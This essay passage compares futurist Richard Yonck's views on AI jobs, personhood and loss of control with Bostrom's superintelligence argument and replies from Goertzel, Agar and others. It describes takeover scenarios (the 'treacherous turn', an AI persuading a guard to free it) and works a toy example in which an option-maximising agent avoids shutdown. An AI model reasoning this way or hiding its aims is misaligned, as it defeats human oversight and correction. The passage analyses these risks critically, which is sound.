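Yonck therefore wants people to learn new skills while they work, which would mean changing how societies fund, provide and certify education. He also thinks companies should find new roles for staff instead of dismissing a fifth of them in a downturn, because long-serving employees have knowledge that a company can't easily buy. Over the next few decades, he expects people and AI to work in a partnership he calls *hybrid intelligence*. AI would do the repetitive work, while people would do the creative work, handle relationships and check for the AI's mistakes.

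His plan has some historical support. In a companion review of Luke Dormehl's *Thinking Machines*, Kurzweil notes that about 40 per cent of American workers were on farms in 1900 and only 2 per cent in 2015, yet the share of the population in work rose from 31 to 44 per cent. But that change took more than a century, and in many families it happened when children took up different work from their parents. Yonck describes several such changes within one career. Retraining helps only if people can learn new tasks before AI does, and AI's recent results in mathematics and research make it doubtful that creative work will be a safe alternative.

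"Digital serfdom" is harder to assess because Yonck never develops the idea. The phrase comes up in the interview beside "digital feudalism", just after a remark about AI as overlords or slaves. A medieval serf worked a lord's land and wasn't free to leave, so the phrase could describe people who depend in a similar way on the companies that own AI. It could also describe the machines themselves. If it refers to people, retraining won't be enough, because even a highly skilled worker can depend on a company that owns the tools.

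### Overlords or slaves?

Yonck also worries about what people might owe to machines. He told Fisher that Springer would publish his paper on AI personhood later in 2026, though it doesn't seem to have appeared yet. He said it covers whether such personhood is possible, whether it makes sense, what signs to look for and what people should fear about it.

Yonck starts from the view that people can only guess at another being's experience, and that the guess easily goes wrong with machines. He thinks evolution made people quick to see minds in the things around them, because mistaking a snake for a stick can be fatal, while the opposite mistake only means walking around a stick. So people name their boats and cars, and some come to believe that chatbots are conscious.

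His example is ELIZA, a simple chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built at MIT in the mid-1960s. It mostly rephrased what users typed as questions, yet students and colleagues talked to it as if it were a person, even though they knew what it was. Pavliscak, who studies how people relate to technology, told The Austin Chronicle (2017) that ELIZA's users became attached to it anyway because conversation creates an emotional bond. If people can bond with ELIZA, their feelings about a machine are poor evidence that it has a mind.

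Yonck concludes that if a machine might be conscious and nobody can prove whether it is, people face an ethical dilemma: "are we creating our overlords or are we creating slaves?" He told Fisher there was almost no in-between, at least in some respects.

There are quite a few possibilities between overlord and slave, because the two words describe different things. An overlord has power over people, which a machine could have without being conscious. A slave has interests that its owner overrides, and it can be entirely powerless. A conscious machine with modest abilities and a considerate owner might be more like a well-kept animal. It could also be an equal, as Yonck imagines in *Heart of the Machine*. In a scene that Kurzweil recounts in his review, a father forbids his daughter to marry a robot, and she replies that her fiancé is "a cybernetic person with the same rights as us".

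*Ethically Enslaving AI* (2025), for example, proposes a detailed intermediate arrangement with five tiers based on an AI's consciousness, self-awareness and agency. The third tier gives it protections like those in animal welfare law, the fourth keeps it as property but requires strict oversight, and the fifth grants some civil rights but not the right to vote or reproduce. But if an AI on a lower tier is really a person, this is still slavery, as the paper's title indicates.

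*Full Rights Dilemma* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) offers a more careful version of Yonck's worry. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls an AI's personhood "debatable" if it is reasonable to think the AI might be a person and also reasonable to think it falls far short. If people give such a system full rights, they may sacrifice real human interests for something that has none. If they refuse, they may do a person a terrible wrong. Partial rights don't remove the risk, because they could still be too many for a thing or too few for a person. The dilemma doesn't depend on machines having any power, let alone becoming overlords. Developers could avoid it by not building machines whose status would be in doubt, an option Yonck didn't discuss with Fisher.

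Another approach is to stop making personhood depend on consciousness. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) start from two moral powers that the political philosopher John Rawls identified: the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity for a conception of the good, or a view of what is worth pursuing in life. This avoids the question that Yonck says nobody can answer, but a sceptic could still ask whether a machine that talks sensibly about justice has the capacity or only imitates it.

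The law can also separate legal personhood from consciousness, since it already treats companies as persons without supposing that they feel anything. Ohio's House Bill 469 would instead tie the two together. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, the bill would deny AI any legal personhood and declare that no AI system is to be considered conscious. Although a legislature can decide whether AI is a legal person, it can't settle by vote whether AI is conscious.

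Yonck is right that consciousness can't be proved from outside, but people decide how to treat animals without such proof. To do the same for machines, they would need a theory of consciousness that they trusted. In the 2026 draft of *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel recalls that the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, Hakwan Lau and another colleague argued in 2017 that a few straightforward changes could make self-driving cars conscious. Dehaene and Lau are leading defenders of rival theories. Schwitzgebel himself concludes that conscious AI might be impossible in the near term, but that it isn't obviously so.

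### Loss of control and extinction

Yonck appears to have said very little directly about losing control of AI, and less about human extinction. In the Mensa article he calls superintelligent and possibly conscious machines perhaps the most significant development of all, but also "highly speculative". He thinks emotion, or something like it, could be critical to higher machine intelligence, as it was in early human evolution. He doesn't discuss what would happen if such a machine had different values from its builders.

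The publisher's description of *Heart of the Machine* mentions machines that feel and "break free from our control", but presents this as an anxiety society already has, with the films *Her* and *Ex Machina* as examples. One of the book's last chapters is about AI in fiction. The talks Yonck offers on the speakers' site *Futurist Richard Yonck* cover subjects such as work, health care, farming and emotional machines, and none is about extinction.

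The closest Yonck comes to a position on loss of control is an argument reported second-hand in Kurzweil's review, that merging with future superintelligent AI is "our best strategy for ensuring a beneficial outcome". This implies that the outcome could otherwise be bad. The idea is presumably that people can't lose control to a superintelligence if they are part of it. But they would have to merge before anyone built a separate superintelligence, and people who refused to merge, or couldn't afford to, would not be protected. Kurzweil has himself long argued for merging, so his summary may give the idea more weight than Yonck does.

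## How his position compares with Bostrom's

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument that AI could cause human extinction. Yonck accepts more of this argument than would be expected from his doubts about AGI, but he does not address some of its most important steps.

### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom begins by claiming that superintelligence is possible. According to *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), Bostrom considers several routes to it, including fast emulations of human brains and genetic enhancement, but thinks AI software is the most plausible because people can copy it, edit it and give it more memory. He gives no firm date, but reads expert opinion as implying a "fairly sizeable chance" of human-level machines by the middle of the century.

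Bostrom argues that the step from human-level intelligence to superintelligence, the *takeoff*, may be fast. In his model, the rate at which intelligence grows equals the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of doing so, and an intelligence explosion can therefore begin once an AI does most of the work of improving itself. A fast takeoff might last days or even minutes, and one project could get so far ahead that nobody could stop it.

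The *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a machine would not become kind just by becoming more intelligent. For example, Brundage sees no contradiction in an agent as clever as Einstein whose final goal is to count the blades of grass in a yard.

The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that a few intermediate aims help with almost any final goal. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. The grass-counter, for example, can't count after it is shut down, and more computers would let it check its count more thoroughly. It might treat people as obstacles or raw material without hating them.

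Bostrom concludes that people must solve the *control problem*, how to control what a superintelligence does, before building one. Trial and error could fail because a weak AI with bad goals has a reason to cooperate until it is strong, a danger he calls the "treacherous turn". An AI might also follow its instructions too literally, for example by paralysing people's faces into permanent smiles when told to make them smile. Locking the AI up is unreliable because it might persuade a guard to release it, so its designers have to get its motives right. Agar (2016), in *Don’t Worry about Superintelligence*, quotes Bostrom's verdict that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome".

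### The later versions

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the stronger claim that disaster is almost certain, because developers train AI systems without being able to choose precisely which goals the systems acquire. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) reports that they want a global ban on advanced AI, its computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms. They seem to favour building superintelligence, but only after a very long delay.

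Bostrom himself has moved the other way. In the 2026 paper he compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds, whose death rate implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it now has a probability $x$ of killing everyone, the launch raises life expectancy when

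$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

which is true for any $x$ below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success brought people only 20 extra years, the limit would be $1 - 40/60$, or 33 per cent.

Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the danger. Let $m_0$ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), $m_1$ the rate after a successful launch (1/1400), and $r$ the rate at which research shrinks the risk. His solution amounts to launching once the risk has fallen to

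$$P^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}$$

If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, $r$ is about 0.105 and $P^*$ is about 19 per cent. A world that starts with a 50 per cent risk should wait about nine years, and one that starts with 10 per cent should launch at once. At 19 per cent, another year of research would cut the risk by about two percentage points, roughly the share of people who would die of other causes that year.

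In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best choice is often to pause for months or a few years after AGI exists but before it is fully deployed, when researchers can study the real system. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But he warns that a poorly implemented pause could drive the work into secret or military programmes, and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

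These calculations count only people alive today. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström points out that Bostrom's earlier work gave enormous weight to future generations, and that Bostrom hasn't withdrawn his view that AI could plausibly cause extinction. Häggström also objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent, and proposes that developers should at least have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

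Bostrom accepts part of this. In a note above the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he left the analysis based on minimising existential risk for future work, which "might never get done". He told Levy, in *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity’s ‘Big Retirement’*, that he is a "fretful optimist" and that the paper covers only one aspect of the question. The 97 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to what humanity should do. A patient can consent to surgery, but most of the people who would bear the risk from superintelligence haven't been asked, and human extinction, unlike a failed operation, would prevent all future births.

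### Where Yonck agrees and where he doesn't

In *Future Minds*, Yonck accepts Bostrom's starting point that machines may surpass people. His objection to language models concerns one route to superintelligence, and Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on that route.

Yonck disagrees with Bostrom mainly over timing and route. His doubts about timing concern when machines will reach a very high level, while Bostrom's takeoff is the interval between human-level AI and superintelligence. Someone could expect human-level AI in 2080 and still think that superintelligence would follow within a week. Yonck doesn't appear to have said how long he thinks a takeoff would last.

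His view that specialised systems beat general ones gives him some reason to expect a slow takeoff, and it resembles an objection by the economist Robin Hanson, which Brundage quotes. Hanson argues that intelligence is a collection of many separate mental skills, so there is no single place to improve it and one project is unlikely to leave the rest of the world behind. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it improve faster. Yoshua Bengio suggested in 2015 that complexity might limit machines as it limits people, though he had become much less doubtful by 2025.

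Yonck's view of machine goals is close to Bostrom's. *Future Minds* accepts that the motives of future machines may become "vastly different" from human ones. Yonck is predicting what machines will want, while Bostrom's orthogonality thesis concerns what they could want, but either claim rules out the idea that a more intelligent machine must share human values. Yonck's suggestion that higher machine intelligence may need something like emotion complicates this a little. A machine with feelings might care about people, but it might also feel fear or anger, or care intensely about something else.

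Yonck doesn't seem to address instrumental convergence directly, and he has no developed answer to the control problem beyond merging with AI, an idea Kurzweil attributes to him. He does want early standards for machines that read emotions, and the case for acting early is stronger if the technology might resist correction.

Yonck's later date doesn't refute Bostrom's argument, because none of Bostrom's premises includes a date. Brundage complains that newspaper critics of *Superintelligence* often pointed to the limits of existing AI and so missed one of the book's main points, which is that the safety problem is hard enough to need serious research even if superintelligence is decades away.

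A later date changes what is urgent. If superintelligence is 50 years off, the case for an emergency ban is much weaker, and surveillance, fraud and the loss of jobs deserve more of today's attention. Researchers would also have time to test safety methods on weaker systems. But *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's reasoning, includes the premise that society will prepare seriously only once many people take the prospect seriously. Telling people that superintelligence is a distant concern could therefore waste some of the extra time.

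Under Bostrom's 2026 assumptions, a long wait for superintelligence isn't good news, because he notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year, and a successful superintelligence might have saved many of them.

### An agent that keeps its options open

Yonck favours defining intelligence as acting to maximise future freedom of action. This brings him closer to the writers on existential risk than he seems to have noticed. The following example is an inference from that definition and doesn't come from Yonck or Bostrom.

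Suppose an agent can either keep running or let its operators shut it down. If it keeps running, it can reach four equally likely outcomes. If it shuts down, there is only one. Path entropy, the measure of open futures behind causal entropic forcing, gives the following values when Boltzmann's constant is set to 1:

$$S_{\text{running}} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39 \qquad S_{\text{shutdown}} = \ln 1 = 0$$

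An agent that maximises this quantity avoids shutdown even if it doesn't fear death and has no plan for the four outcomes. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' simulated agent behaved much the same way when it ran low on energy.

The result depends on which futures one counts. If the operators were going to restart the agent with new abilities and eight possible outcomes, shutdown would score $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$ and the agent would accept it, provided it looked far enough ahead. A designer could also count people's options instead of the machine's. Yonck doesn't specify in his definition whose freedom matters, a distinction that is crucial for safety.

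In the io9 interview, Wissner-Gross suggested that intelligence may emerge from the effort to take control of possible futures, rather than the other way around, as people assume. Yonck uses the same definition to explain how minds fit into cosmic history, but he does not include this warning.

Alexander Turner, Logan Smith and colleagues proved a related theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), but their agents don't value options for their own sake. They model the world as a finite set of states, each with a reward, and work out what an agent that always chose perfectly would do. If one choice leads to a copy of everything another choice offers, and more, then under certain conditions most ways of assigning the rewards make the choice with more options at least as good as the other.

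If rewards are assigned at random to the five outcomes above, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, and the agent can reach four of them only by staying on. An agent that simply wanted the best outcome would therefore avoid shutdown under 80 per cent of these goals.

The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of the world and chooses perfectly, which no real system does. It also gives rearrangements of the rewards equal weight, but developers don't pick goals at random. A system trained with a reward doesn't necessarily pursue that reward as its goal, either. Turner himself later warned against using the theorem to forecast how trained systems will behave. The theorem does show that an agent can avoid shutdown without an instinct for survival, but it doesn't establish how often real machines will do so. The example based on Yonck's definition has a similar limit, because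 no developer has to build a machine that maximises its own options.

### Scenarios and worst cases

Yonck and Bostrom also use different methods. Scenario planners look for decisions that would turn out reasonably well in most of the futures they describe. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom prioritizes avoiding the worst outcome.

The case for Bostrom's approach is that extinction is permanent. If a disaster killed 99 per cent of humanity, the survivors might rebuild and learn from the mistake, but extinction would leave nobody to do so. With about eight billion people alive, even a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone means an expected loss of 80 million lives, not counting future generations.

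The case for scenarios is that nobody knows whether the chance is 1 per cent, or far higher or lower. If only the worst outcome counts, a small and uncertain probability can justify almost any sacrifice. There is also more than one terrible outcome, since enforcing a worldwide ban could itself create a lasting tyranny. Steve Fuller objected in a 2015 piece for IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, that Bostrom treats risk as a threat and never as an opportunity. Fuller also thought a disaster that killed a large part of humanity was much more likely than one that killed everybody. A planner who thought only about extinction could easily neglect the smaller disaster.

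But scenario planners don't have to leave out extinction. Fisher mentions that Herman Kahn, one of the founders of Yonck's field, was working on scenarios of nuclear war in the 1950s. A futurist could write a scenario in which people lose control of AI, then ask what the early signs would be and which preparations would be useful even if it never happened. Yonck seems to have put his emphasis elsewhere, though his method doesn't require that. Bostrom has moved towards weighing several futures in his 2026 paper, which treats every available path as dangerous.

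### Two fuller replies to Bostrom

Ben Goertzel and the philosopher Nicholas Agar both reject Bostrom's pessimism. Each identifies the step in Bostrom's argument that he disputes and proposes a response to the danger that remains. Yonck has not done either in any detail.

Goertzel builds AGI systems himself, so he has a stake in the debate. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, agrees with Bostrom that superintelligence is very likely possible, that machines may reach it by improving themselves, and that their goals would probably change as they did so. He disagrees with Bostrom about whether human extinction would probably follow. He expected human-level AGI within one or two decades, sooner than Yonck does.

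He mainly objects that Bostrom treats what is possible as probable. Thermodynamics permits a person's head to reassemble itself into a robotic three-headed chicken, but nobody worries about that. Even if a brilliant machine could in principle want nothing except paperclips, the practical question is which minds people will make. People will design and teach these machines, so their minds won't be random draws from all possible minds.

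This is a good reply to anyone who infers doom from orthogonality alone, but it doesn't show that the teaching will succeed. Goertzel also disputes instrumental convergence, arguing that machines determined to preserve their identity and goals would lose to rivals free to create quite different successors. Even if he is right, a contest won by whichever machine builds the most powerful successor gives no obvious advantage to machines that care about people.

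He proposes developing AGI in the open, so that many people can examine and improve it, and making it cooperative by nature. He also suggests an "AGI Nanny", a system that would protect humanity from dangerous technologies while more advanced AI emerged gradually. But the nanny would have to be very powerful and trustworthy, so people would need to solve much of the control problem before they could safely switch it on.

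Agar thinks Bostrom conflates two claims. The first is that people could do little to stop a superintelligence that had decided to exterminate them. The second is that progress in AI is likely to produce such a machine. Bostrom's stories about escapes and trickery support only the first claim, which gives no reason to delay research unless the second is also true.

Agar expects researchers to solve the control problem as AI develops. He compares it to building a longer-lasting car battery, where engineers know roughly where to look, and contrasts it with fetching a live *Tyrannosaurus* from the past, which nobody knows how to start doing. He thinks the first independent machines will be clumsy, so their bad goals will be easy to notice. A medical AI with the goal of giving people cancer might suddenly recommend tobacco and sunbeds. Programmers could correct it, much as parents correct a child,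 and other AIs could help to restrain the rare failures. He accepts that some risk of extinction would remain, but compares it to the small risk of a heart attack during a morning run, which is worth taking for the benefits.

Yonck's argument depends on bad goals showing while people can still correct them, which has become harder to assume. His example of a clumsy agent was IBM's Watson, which could name Christchurch in a quiz but couldn't plan a trip there, something current AI agents can do. He also expected programmers to rewrite "any offending lines of code", but a trained neural network's goals aren't written in lines of code that a programmer can find and change. Häggström adds that there is growing evidence of situational awareness in current systems, meaning some knowledge of their own circumstances. Such knowledge could help a misaligned system hide its aims.

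Yonck could still use much of Agar's argument, because decades in which machines remained limited would give people many chances to find and correct mistakes. But he would need to explain how people could tell if that period was ending sooner than he expected, and what they should do then.
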